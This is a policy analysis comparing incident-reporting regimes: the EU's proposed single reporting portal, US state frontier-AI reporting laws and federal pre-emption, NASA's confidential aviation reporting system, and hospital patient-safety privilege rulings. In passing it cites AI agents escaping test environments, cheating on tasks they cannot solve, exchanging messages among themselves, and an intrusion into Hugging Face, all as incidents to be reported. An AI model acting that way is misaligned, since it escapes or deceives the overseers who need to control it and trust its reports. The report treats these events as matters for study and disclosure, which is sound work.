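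Under the Commission's proposal, even with a quick agreement, companies would not start using the portal until 18 to 24 months after the law entered into force, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. If the law entered into force in mid-2027, the portal would open around the start of 2029 at the earliest.

### What the portal would save

Under the Commission's plan, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run the portal and forward each report to the right national authority. The portal would cover reports required by NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, a directive on critical organisations and the EU's rules on electronic identity, according to slides from 2025 published by the Council of the EU. Companies could retrieve an earlier report and add to it.

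The telecoms company Telefónica points out in *Regulatory Simplification* that AI incident reports are not on the list. The bank could therefore send four of its five reports through the portal but would have to file the AI Act report separately.

The bank would also still have to write all five reports. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, only the channel for NIS2 reports would change, while the events that require a report, its contents and its deadlines would stay the same. The portal would save the bank from looking up the right offices and perhaps from retyping some facts. That would help during an incident, but it falls well short of the slogan "report once, share many", which Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting* questions in its title.

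The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE supports the portal but asks for it to include the AI Act, with one template and aligned deadlines (*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now*, 2026). With these changes, the bank might need only three reports: a first notice, an update and a final account. Choosing the deadlines would be the hard part. If the AI Act's deadline were cut from 15 days to 72 hours, the first report would probably contain little about the AI system. If DORA's first notice could wait 72 hours, the supervisor would lose its early warning.

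There is no good estimate of the portal's savings. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* gives a figure of at least €1 billion a year, but this covers the whole package, which also changes the rules on cookies and data sharing. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, acknowledged in a June note that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

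### Why governments prefer national portals

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the EU portal in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. They argued that a report is often also a request for help. The national cybersecurity teams that receive reports know the local industries and assist victims during an attack, and companies took years to trust them. An EU portal could weaken that relationship.

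This point is serious because a company may tell more to a team that is helping it than to an online form. But the Commission's portal would forward reports to those same national teams, and companies could still telephone them. The six governments did not present evidence that companies would say less through the portal.

They also warned that a single system holding details of the weaknesses of organisations in 27 countries would be an attractive target, and that its failure could disrupt reporting everywhere. CENTR made the same argument in July. The Commission's plan would require ENISA to manage these risks. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presentation to national officials, treats the portal as technically feasible, but a feasible portal could still be unsafe. American companies have raised the same concern about CISA's future collection of reports.

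Another objection is that few companies would benefit from a central portal. CENTR says that a company based in the EU usually reports to the authorities of one country, even if it does business in many. The companies most likely to report in several countries are based outside the EU. CENTR's members run national domains such as .de and already deal with national authorities, so the portal would offer them little.

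CENTR's argument holds for most data protection and cybersecurity reports, but much less for AI incident reports. Article 73 requires a provider to report to the authority of each country where a serious incident occurred. If a faulty recruitment system discriminated against applicants in 12 countries, its provider could have to file 12 reports, wherever it was based. Article 55 avoids this problem for general-purpose models because their providers send all incident reports to the AI Office.

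The six governments proposed a public website listing where, when and how companies should report, but it would not collect reports. They left deadlines, templates and definitions for later. The website would only save the bank some searching. The governments were right, though, that aligning the rules matters more than building a portal. If the EU built a portal without aligning the rules, the hospital would still have to submit the same description four or five times.

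The Council moved most of the way towards their position. Pisonero's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that more than a dozen countries supported the Council's June draft. The draft combined the EU information website with a national entry point in each country, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the October position keeps that combination. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* adds that the October position includes provisions on a more harmonised framework and on cross-border notifications.

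It is uncertain how much a national entry point would do. Under the June draft, governments would have to take on only one of several core tasks and would be asked only to try to make their systems work together. ENISA would also develop open-source software that any country could use, an idea from Estonia. CENTR, which supports national portals, complained in July that some governments were reducing them to information pages. It thought Parliament was leaning towards the Commission's original EU portal.

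Data protection authorities also want a single portal. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor repeated their support for one in March, according to CENTR's *EU policy update March 2026* (2026). Their support is notable because the authorities receive the reports and would have to work with whatever the portal sent them.

There are no results from the EU portal, and CENTR says national portals remain rare. The Cyber Resilience Act may offer a closer test. Under duties that were due to start in September 2026, makers of connected products must report exploited weaknesses and severe incidents through a platform run by ENISA. The platform's first year should show whether reports reach national teams quickly and whether ENISA can keep them secure.

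### A higher threshold for data breaches

The same proposal would also change which data breaches companies have to report. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from changes of substance. The portal is mostly simplification, but the new reporting threshold is clearly a change of substance.

The GDPR requires companies to tell affected people about a breach only if the risk to them is high. The Commission wants to apply the same test to notices to the data protection authority, which now have a lower threshold. It would also extend the deadline for those notices from 72 to 96 hours and introduce a common template. The Council's June draft kept all three changes.

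The higher threshold would reduce the number of reports far more than any portal would. It would remove most notices about misdirected emails, and it might give officials more time for serious cases. But it would also remove a check on companies' judgement. Today, a company that wrongly decides the risk is not high still has to notify the authority, which can order it to warn the people affected. Under the new rule, if a company made the same mistake, neither the authority nor the people affected would be told.

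For example, if the hospital believed that only a few harmless results had gone astray, it would report nothing to the data protection authority. If the AI system had in fact been sending out results for months, nobody outside could question the hospital's first impression. This may be especially likely with AI failures, because the same error can repeat across many cases before anyone notices the pattern.

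### The OECD's common framework

The OECD has worked on the contents of reports rather than the channel for submitting them. Its common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in February 2025, lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, seven of which are mandatory. The 29 items include the date, the type of harm, the AI model and the task it was performing. Governments can adopt the framework while keeping their own thresholds and deadlines, as they can with FIRE, the format for financial firms.

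If several authorities used the shared form, a developer could keep one record of an incident and draw each report from it. Researchers could also compare incidents across countries, which is difficult today because definitions differ. The main risk is that authorities would require only the seven mandatory items, and so lose details about the model that could help engineers elsewhere. A shared form can also leave out information that matters in one sector, such as the batch number of a medical device.

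The framework has attracted little public opposition, probably because it is voluntary. No government is known to require companies to use it. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's draft template covers different information, so a developer could not send the Commission the same form and expect it to be complete.

### Copying California's definition

New York and Illinois harmonised their laws with California's in the simplest way, by copying its definition of a critical safety incident and the four items that a report must contain. A developer's lawyers can decide once whether an event qualifies, and the developer can send the same short report to all four offices that receive reports in the three states. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025, she presented it as a "unified benchmark" with California.

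New York and Illinois did not copy California's 15-day deadline. A developer with business in all three states must be ready to report within 72 hours, so the longer deadline no longer gives it much relief. The extra time could still be useful, since a developer might send New York and Illinois what it knows on the third day and give Cal OES a better account on the fifteenth. But none of the laws requires the later report to be fuller, and a lawyer worried about contradictions would probably send the same text to all three states.

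Copying also spreads any weakness in the original, such as the gap that left the Hugging Face intrusion unreported in California. The definitions may also diverge, because New York and Illinois copied California's words into their own statutes, and a change in California does not change the other two. If California's legislature follows the state government's November recommendation to expand incident reporting, developers will face different thresholds until New York and Illinois make the same change. Officials and courts in the three states could also interpret the same words differently, particularly the requirement that deception "materially" increase catastrophic risk. The three laws have not yet operated together, because the New York and Illinois duties start on 1 January 2027.

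### Deferring to a federal standard

SB 53 lets a developer meet California's incident reporting duty by following a federal standard that Cal OES has designated. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The developer must tell Cal OES that it will follow the designated standard, and if it then fails to do so, it also breaks California law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

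New York and Illinois have similar clauses. If all three states accepted the same federal rule, a developer could file a single federal report instead of four reports. Each state would decide separately, though, and one refusal would leave some duplication.

States could lose access to information about incidents. A federal standard can qualify in California even if it does not require reports to the state, so Cal OES might never learn of an incident at a company based there. The state could punish a developer for breaking the federal rule, but would struggle to detect the breach without the federal reports. Cal OES's yearly summary might also omit every incident reported only to the federal government. An agreement to share reports would solve most of these problems, and the law does not prevent one.

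In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature accepted only federal standards for incident reporting, so a report to the AI Office does not replace one to Cal OES. That was probably safer for California, since the Code's threshold differs from the state's and the AI Office has no obligation to warn Californian officials.

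Cal OES has made no publicly known designations so far. It has little to designate because Congress has not required frontier developers to report safety incidents.

### Federal pre-emption

Under SB 53, California decides whether a federal rule is good enough. Federal pre-emption would take that decision away, because federal law would override state laws whether or not the states agreed. SB 53 itself pre-empts local rules by barring California's cities and counties from adopting new ones on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

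The Trump administration and many technology companies and investors support federal pre-emption, arguing that developers cannot reasonably follow different AI rules in 50 states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state reporting duties remained in place.

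Congress has been less willing to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. Opponents of such bans, who include many state officials from both parties, object to losing state protections before Congress has written any federal ones. Congress is not known to have passed any law since then that displaces the state reporting duties.

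The complaint about 50 different rules is weak for incident reporting by frontier developers. Only three states require it, they share a definition, and the reports are short. NHTSA estimated that an average crash report costs roughly $250. Even if an AI incident report cost a hundred times as much, four reports would cost $100,000, a small sum for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. The complaint may be stronger for state AI laws on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, where the rules differ more.

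The effect of pre-emption on learning would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress banned those laws without creating a federal duty to report, frontier developers could choose whether to tell any American authority about most safety incidents. A federal duty with a lower threshold than California's could reveal more incidents than the three state laws do together, including escapes from test environments that harmed nobody. But if Congress also withheld the reports from the states, as federal law does with parts of NHTSA's crash reports, state officials could not learn of dangers from them and would have to wait for the federal government to act.

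## Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has had overlapping reporting systems for half a century. In the United States, aircraft operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and many airlines run reporting programmes with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. One event can fall under two or three of these systems, but each collects different information for a different purpose.

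### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), a monthly safety newsletter.

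The other airline was United. *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, says that United had reported the incident but that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. If so, reporting alone was not enough to prevent the crash, because nobody was responsible for passing on the warning.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in April 1975 and offered to waive penalties, but pilots and controllers largely refused to take part. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) traces their distrust to an earlier study of near collisions, in which they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied. The FAA could also suspend their licences, and it ran the air traffic control system that many reports would criticise.

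The FAA asked NASA to act as an "honest broker" between itself and the people it regulated, because NASA had no power to punish pilots and already employed researchers who studied human error in flight. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA ran it and the FAA paid for it. To win over pilots' and controllers' organisations, the FAA agreed that the database would not identify the airline or the make and model of aircraft.

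### What happens to a report

One report from the late 1970s shows how the system works. On a dark night, a controller cleared a pilot to fly directly to Las Vegas airport and descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot, worried about the terrain, asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning it was 4,800 feet. After landing safely, the pilot wrote to NASA.

Specialists at NASA read every report within three days, and in 2012 they typically took just over one day, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, both with the reporter's name attached. An analyst checks the other reports for urgent dangers and may phone the reporter with questions. In 1979 analysts tried to call about 16% of reporters and reached roughly 70% of those.

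The analyst then removes anything that could identify the reporter, for example by replacing the airport with "ZZZ". NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing. In the system's early years, NASA destroyed the original report after 45 days. Once the report was destroyed, NASA had no name to give to the FAA or a court, but nobody could go back to the reporter to check the story.

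If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that could fix it. The Las Vegas report was the second to describe a controller assigning 3,500 feet where the ground was too high. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at the airport. NASA also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and in its newsletter, so a pilot at any airline can read them.

NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of February's reports, and air traffic controllers filed 3%. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or one for every 246 reports. In the reporting program's first quarter, it issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, or one for every 11, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

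Many of today's reports may describe problems NASA already knows about, and one alert can draw on several reports. But NASA may also lack the staff to learn more from them. Some years ago, Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed all the reports and that funding had been flat since 1997. InvestigateWest also found that only about a fifth of the reports were made public, partly because of the budget.

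### The limits of the protection

The FAA may not use a report to NASA to discipline anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. It may still learn of the violation another way, such as from a controller who saw it. AVweb's *NASA Forms* explains that the FAA can then investigate and record the violation, but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, not criminal and reported to NASA within ten days. This waiver of penalties does not cover accidents or people with another violation in the previous five years. It applies only to FAA penalties, so an employer can still dismiss a pilot and an injured passenger can still sue.

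The protection was broader until 1979, when one report still shielded everyone involved in an incident. The FAA told Congress that this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, compared with 324 that the agency completed. It also said that at least one airline had handed out blank forms and told pilots to file whenever they might have broken a rule. The system's defenders replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed.

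Under the compromise that followed, only people who file a report themselves escape the penalty. Eisenbraun expected this to produce more reports of each incident. These duplicates can be useful because a captain and a controller may each know something the other does not.

### Accident reports, airline programmes and European law

Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents. The NTSB then investigates the cause, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone or force the FAA to follow its advice.

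The Aviation Safety Action Program works inside individual airlines. The airline and the FAA sign an agreement, usually together with the employees' union, and a committee with one member from each party reviews employees' reports. Employees whose reports the committee accepts generally avoid penalties, unless they broke a rule intentionally, committed a crime or were under the influence of drugs or alcohol. The committee knows which airline and aircraft were involved, so it can check the facts and arrange a remedy such as extra training. NASA's reporting system is better placed to spread lessons to other airlines.

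One such programme, for charter operators, received 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. The foundation interpreted a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that its members had become safer, but it also plans to watch for reporting fatigue. The totals alone do not show whether members had fewer safety problems or were reporting fewer of them.

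Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, which is a small working example of a single entry point. A controller files a report once, and a contractor sends it to both the review committee and NASA.

The European Union combined mandatory and voluntary reporting in Regulation 376/2014. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed events, normally to their employer, within 72 hours of learning of them. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. For controllers, the list includes bird strikes, near collisions and aircraft that come too close together. A leaflet from aviationreporting.eu (2024) also urges controllers to report anything else they consider relevant to safety.

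The regulation protects reporters through what it calls a just culture. People do not face punishment for actions in line with their training and experience, but this protection does not cover gross negligence or deliberate violations. Governments may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies.

Employers must also analyse the events. If they find an actual or potential safety risk, they must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Like the Code of Practice for AI, the system requires a quick warning and a later explanation. In aviation, however, one report passes from employee to employer to authority, whereas AI developers report to each office separately.

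| System | Who reports | Who receives the report | Protection for the reporter | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reporting (US) | Aircraft operators, by law | NTSB | None from FAA penalties | Public investigation and recommendations |
| ASRS (US) | Anyone, voluntarily | NASA | Identity removed; limited waiver of FAA penalties | Alerts, public database and newsletter |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (US) | Employees, voluntarily | Committee of airline, FAA and usually union | No penalty for most accepted reports | Remedies at the airline |
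| Regulation 376/2014 (EU) | Individuals and employers, by law for listed events | Employer, then national authority | Just culture rules | Analysis by the employer, checked by the authority |

### Whether protection leads to more reports

An American experiment in reporting near collisions is often cited as evidence that immunity matters. Before 1968, many pilots and controllers kept quiet about near collisions because they feared punishment, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). From January 1968, the agency promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report revealed a violation. It ended the promise on 31 December 1971 but still invited reports and said it would respond with corrections, not discipline, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972).

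Eisenbraun cites 1979 testimony to Congress that reports then fell so sharply that they were no longer useful. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. No counts from before and after are known, and the witness was arguing to keep immunity in ASRS. Eisenbraun also says the immunity lasted about a year, but FAA circulars show that it lasted four. The agency cancelled its special reporting form the same day immunity ended, which could have reduced reports too.

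The handover to NASA in 1976 is a better test of who should receive reports, because the FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975. Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to the same hearings. Part of the increase was probably because pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had opposed the FAA's programme, told their members to use NASA's.

A Dutch case shows how prosecution can discourage reporting. In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, whom the court found partly to blame but did not punish. Reports from controllers fell by 50%, according to a FlightGlobal article by Moxon, apparently because the prospect of a trial deterred them even without a penalty.

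Fear of sanctions kept Danish air traffic controllers from reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory but also confidential and free of punishment for the reporter, as described in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Anyone who breaches the confidentiality can be punished. A law can therefore require reports and also protect the people who make them, but the American AI laws do not combine the two.

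Fear can also increase the number of reports. According to a column in Flying, the main American pilots' union advised its members to report even the most minor deviations after the FAA began sending pilots warning letters over small ones. The columnist expected an overload of trivial reports. These would be defensive and contain little useful information, like the early filings about immaterial cyber incidents.

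### What the reports changed

Some reports have led directly to repairs. In 1979, alerts from NASA prompted one major airport to resurface a runway that was slippery when wet, and led others to correct charts and improve markings. NASA also credits ASRS with a part in broader changes, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of flight and the development of equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft.

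ASRS was only one influence on these changes, and NASA has an interest in emphasising its role. In 1979, the FAA's regional directors unanimously said that the system had given them no significant data they did not already have. They had an interest too, since the agency was trying to withdraw the immunity. An advisory committee that year found proven safety benefits but acknowledged that ASRS had not yet caused significant changes in aviation organisations.

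Nobody has shown that confidential reporting by itself lowered the accident rate. Aircraft, training and navigation improved over the same decades, and NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. The reports also cannot be used to calculate error rates, because people choose whether to file them. Air traffic controllers filed 44.5% of early ASRS reports but only 3% of those in February 2026, probably more because they have a separate reporting programme than because their work improved.

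The FAA's record of near collisions shows how misleading incident counts can be. After the agency dismissed most of its controllers during a strike in 1981, it cited falling reports of near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress (Moore 1987), describes how a consumer group then found many field reports that had never reached the FAA's database. Reports had in fact been rising, and the agency raised its totals from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

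Even the corrected totals were a poor measure of danger. Pilots reported 758 near collisions in 1985, yet that year had the second-lowest number of mid-air collisions in two decades. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989) adds that much of the data is subjective and that only reported events are known.

### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington. NTSB (2026) told Congress that all 67 people on the two aircraft died.

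The FAA already had data showing the danger. Airliners and helicopters came close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024, and 85 of those encounters were extremely close, according to Flying. The NTSB also reviewed voluntary safety reports and FAA data going back to 2011 and found that the vast majority of reported encounters happened as aircraft approached to land (The Washington Times, 2025).

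In its probable cause finding, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failing to review its routes and data regularly, and not acting on earlier recommendations. The Army took little part in safety reporting systems and did not monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The Army's safety staff therefore did not realise that helicopters routinely flew above the permitted altitude.

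Detection and reporting had largely worked on the civilian side, and several sources had identified the same location, but nobody changed the route in time. Thousands of close encounters without a crash may even have been reassuring. Researchers cited by Georgetown University warn that airlines can mistake a near miss for proof that their safety systems work.

The crash also shows a drawback of NASA's independence. Connell told the Flight Safety Foundation that ASRS does not take part in enforcement, corrective action or follow-up, which helps people trust it. But an alert then has no effect unless the organisation that receives it decides to act. A law could keep the reporter's protection and still require the regulator to answer each alert by a deadline, giving reasons if it does nothing.

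### Who would report AI failures

No AI equivalent of ASRS is known to exist. The closest proposals are Robusto's voluntary national hub and the penalty-free system that Wei and Heim suggest for companies.

The first difficulty is that ASRS protects individuals, while AI reporting laws apply to companies. A pilot who reports a mistake may keep their licence. An AI engineer has no licence to lose, and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets. Waiving government fines would not protect them from either. California's whistleblower rules offer some protection, but whistleblowing usually means accusing someone else, and NASA (2017) stresses that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system.

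Even good legal protection would not remove every reason to stay silent. The psychologist Hudson notes in *Drawing the Line* that people in aviation also stay quiet because they might look unprofessional or because their superiors do not want to hear bad news. Engineers who noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in May 2026 could have had similar worries.

Giving the company immunity would be a bigger concession. A single developer's mistake can affect millions of users, and full immunity could encourage the risk-taking that Arlen and Kraakman warned about. Lawmakers could follow ASRS, which excludes accidents, and protect only reports of near misses. Under this rule, OpenAI could have reported the agents' messages in May without risking a fine, and other developers might have checked their own test environments. The rule would not have covered the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

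### Secret models and small numbers of developers

Airlines compete for passengers, but they fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports. If one crew reports misreading a chart, another airline's crew can use the warning the next day. Each leading AI developer builds its own models and keeps the details secret, so some lessons will not transfer. Other lessons will, such as how agents escape test environments or cheat on tasks they cannot solve.

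Businesses that use AI models resemble airlines more than the developers do. Two hospitals that use the same model are like two airlines that fly the same aircraft, and neither gains much by hiding a fault in it from the other. The state AI laws leave these businesses out, so a confidential reporting system for them would add new witnesses' accounts to the developer's.

Concealing who sent an AI report would be harder because only a few companies build frontier models, whereas thousands of pilots fly similar routes. A description of an unusual failure may be enough to identify the company. Removing the name and version of an AI model could also hide the fact that other users most need, while a report about a controller's confusing instruction lost little without the aircraft's make and model.

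Reports about AI agents can also contain far more sensitive material than a pilot's one-page account. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest collecting message histories, execution logs and lists of connected systems, any of which might contain personal data or trade secrets. Their experts warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. An organization receiving these reports could limit the risk by publishing only a short summary of the cause, but it would still have to store the evidence securely while analyzing it.

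Experience in other fields, such as low participation in the railway version of ASRS, also gives reason for caution. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* reports that reviews have consistently found little evidence that incident reporting systems made patients safer. It also questions whether a model from aviation suits medicine, where a confidential inquiry can conflict with a patient's right to the truth.

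### Who could receive the reports

A trusted receiver of AI incident reports would need technical staff and secure systems, and it must not have the power to punish. Cal OES and the AI Office are poor candidates, because Cal OES may share reports with other state agencies and the AI Office enforces the AI Act. NASA has decades of experience protecting people who file reports, but would have to hire people who understand frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that does not regulate companies, is another possibility. METR has the expertise and has already examined incidents inside OpenAI, but a private organisation cannot waive a government's penalties.

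Separating the receiver of reports from the regulator makes enforcement harder. Bommasani and colleagues want incident reports to help existing regulators deal with risks and find gaps in their powers. A regulator that saw only anonymous summaries could spot a new type of failure but could not order a particular company to fix it. Aviation handles this by requiring accident reports in addition to the confidential ones, and AI would probably need both.

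The number of authorities is another obstacle. In 1976 the FAA could promise pilots protection from nearly all the penalties they feared, because it was the only agency that could suspend their licences. An AI developer faces three state attorneys general, federal agencies, the AI Office and private lawsuits. If California waived its fines for a confidential report, New York could still impose its own if it learned of the event from another source. Congress could bind all the American authorities, much as it barred regulators from basing enforcement on reports to CISA, but it could not bind the AI Office.

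## Incident reporting in hospitals

American hospitals report some of the same mistakes under two kinds of law. A federal law protects reports that hospitals write to learn from their mistakes, while many states require reports so that officials can hold them accountable. When an injured patient sues and asks for a report, a court may have to decide whether the federal protection applies.

### The Patient Safety Act of 2005

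In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. It blamed most errors on faulty systems and conditions rather than reckless individuals. But hospitals had little reason to compare their errors, because a patient's lawyers might obtain the analysis and use it in court. Congress responded by passing the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

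The Act set up a voluntary scheme. A hospital that joins creates a "patient safety evaluation system", an internal process for collecting and analysing reports. The hospital sends material to a patient safety organisation, a body certified by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which analyses the reports and sends back advice. A national network of databases combines the results so that other hospitals can use them.

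The Act protects "patient safety work product". This includes reports and analyses that could improve care and that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it, as well as the hospital's own deliberations within its evaluation system. Patients' lawyers cannot obtain this material and courts cannot admit it as evidence, with narrow exceptions for matters such as crimes.

The Act protects the hospital's documents, and so the hospital itself, whereas NASA's aviation system protects individuals. This makes the Act a closer model for AI developers.

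The protection does not cover medical records, other original records, or information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system. Sending a copy of this separate information to a patient safety organisation does not make it protected. The Act also leaves state reporting duties in place. Most of the court cases depend on whether a report counts as separate because state law required the hospital to write it.

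### What states and Medicare require

In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report some kinds of harm (Maxwell, 2025, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*). Most of these laws cover only a short list of serious events. In Florida, staff must tell their hospital's risk manager about an adverse incident within three business days, and the hospital must report the most serious incidents to a state agency within 15 days.

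Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves older people, separately requires hospitals to report certain infections through a system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Hospitals that do not report them can lose 1% of their Medicare payments.

HHS foresaw that hospitals might have to keep two sets of records, so its 2008 rule let them put everything into the evaluation system. Information there stayed protected until the hospital removed it for a required report to the state. Court rulings in Kentucky and Florida later made this arrangement much riskier for hospitals.

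### The Kentucky and Florida cases

Luvetta Goff died of complications from elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A surgical nurse had apparently filed a report through the hospital's evaluation system on the day of the operation, and Goff's estate asked for it. A lower appeals court said the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protected only "self-examining analysis" from disclosure. Scott (2014), writing for the Kentucky Supreme Court in *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, rejected that test as too narrow because the Act also covers the data behind an analysis.

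The doctors the estate was suing still could not rely on the Act. Kentucky's regulations require hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, so Scott treated the nurse's report as an ordinary hospital record, even though it was in the protected system.

In May 2016 HHS issued guidance that supported part of this reasoning. HHS said Congress had not designed the Act to keep patients from getting records they could have obtained before 2005, or to excuse hospitals from their duties to outside bodies. A hospital could no longer assume a report was protected from disclosure just because the only copy was in its evaluation system.

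Kentucky's court softened its position four months later in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016). A man whose wife had died after surgery had asked for every incident report, investigation report and root cause analysis. The court set aside an order to hand them over and sent the case back to the trial judge. Horty Springer's *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), a law firm's summary, describes the ruling as a retreat from Tibbs, in which no majority of the judges had agreed on the reasoning. A hospital could now keep material that served both federal and state purposes in its evaluation system, but the information it needed for its state duties was not privileged.

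Florida's dispute involved a much broader right of access. In 2004 more than 80% of voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which lets patients see any record of an "adverse medical incident". The term includes events that involved other patients or that could have caused injury but did not. A Florida hospital that records a near miss may therefore be creating evidence for a future lawsuit.

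Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, which her brother blamed on negligence at Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville. The hospital gave his lawyers the reports it had filed with the state and two internal reports about her care. It withheld other internal reports because it had placed them in its evaluation system. A state appeals court accepted that reason, but the Florida Supreme Court rejected it.

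Pariente (2017), in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, reasoned that Florida law requires hospitals to create and keep incident reports, so they exist separately from the federal scheme, and a hospital could not make them secret by choosing where to store them. The day before the hearing, the two sides had agreed to drop the case, but the court decided it anyway because otherwise every trial court in the state would have had to follow the appeals court.

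Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) then asked the US Supreme Court whether a state could override Congress's definition in this way. The court declined to hear the case that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*, so the question remains unsettled nationally.

Later rulings have given incident reports more protection. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022), a Florida appeals court considered a report that an employee wrote 12 days after a birth about the newborn's breathing difficulties. The child was later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. The court found the report privileged because state law had not required the hospital to produce it and the hospital had sent it to its patient safety organisation. The family took the case to the Florida Supreme Court, but the case settled in February 2024, according to the American Association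 for Justice's *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023).

In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Supreme Court of Kentucky considered two documents about one patient's fall. Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis* (2026) explains that the hospital had to hand over the incident report, which staff wrote straight after the fall to meet state requirements. The root cause analysis, which the hospital prepared for and sent to its patient safety organisation, stayed private.

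| Case | Document in dispute | Required by state law? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibbs (Kentucky, 2014) | Nurse's report on the day of surgery | Yes | Not protected |
| Clouse (Kentucky, 2016) | All incident reports and analyses of a death | In part | Information needed for state duties not protected; the rest may be |
| Charles (Florida, 2017) | Internal reports of adverse incidents | Yes | Not protected |
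| Wiles (Florida, 2022) | Safety report about a newborn | No | Protected |
| Kitchen (Kentucky, 2025) | Incident report on a fall | Yes | Not protected |
| Kitchen (Kentucky, 2025) | Root cause analysis of the same fall | No | Protected |

### How the rulings affect what hospitals write

In these two states, an additional duty to report can remove the legal protection a document would otherwise have had, which is a drawback of overlapping mandates separate from the paperwork. A hospital can respond by writing a short factual report for the state and a full analysis for its patient safety organisation, but this is the duplication HHS had tried to prevent. It also gives the hospital's lawyers a reason to include as little as possible in the state's version.

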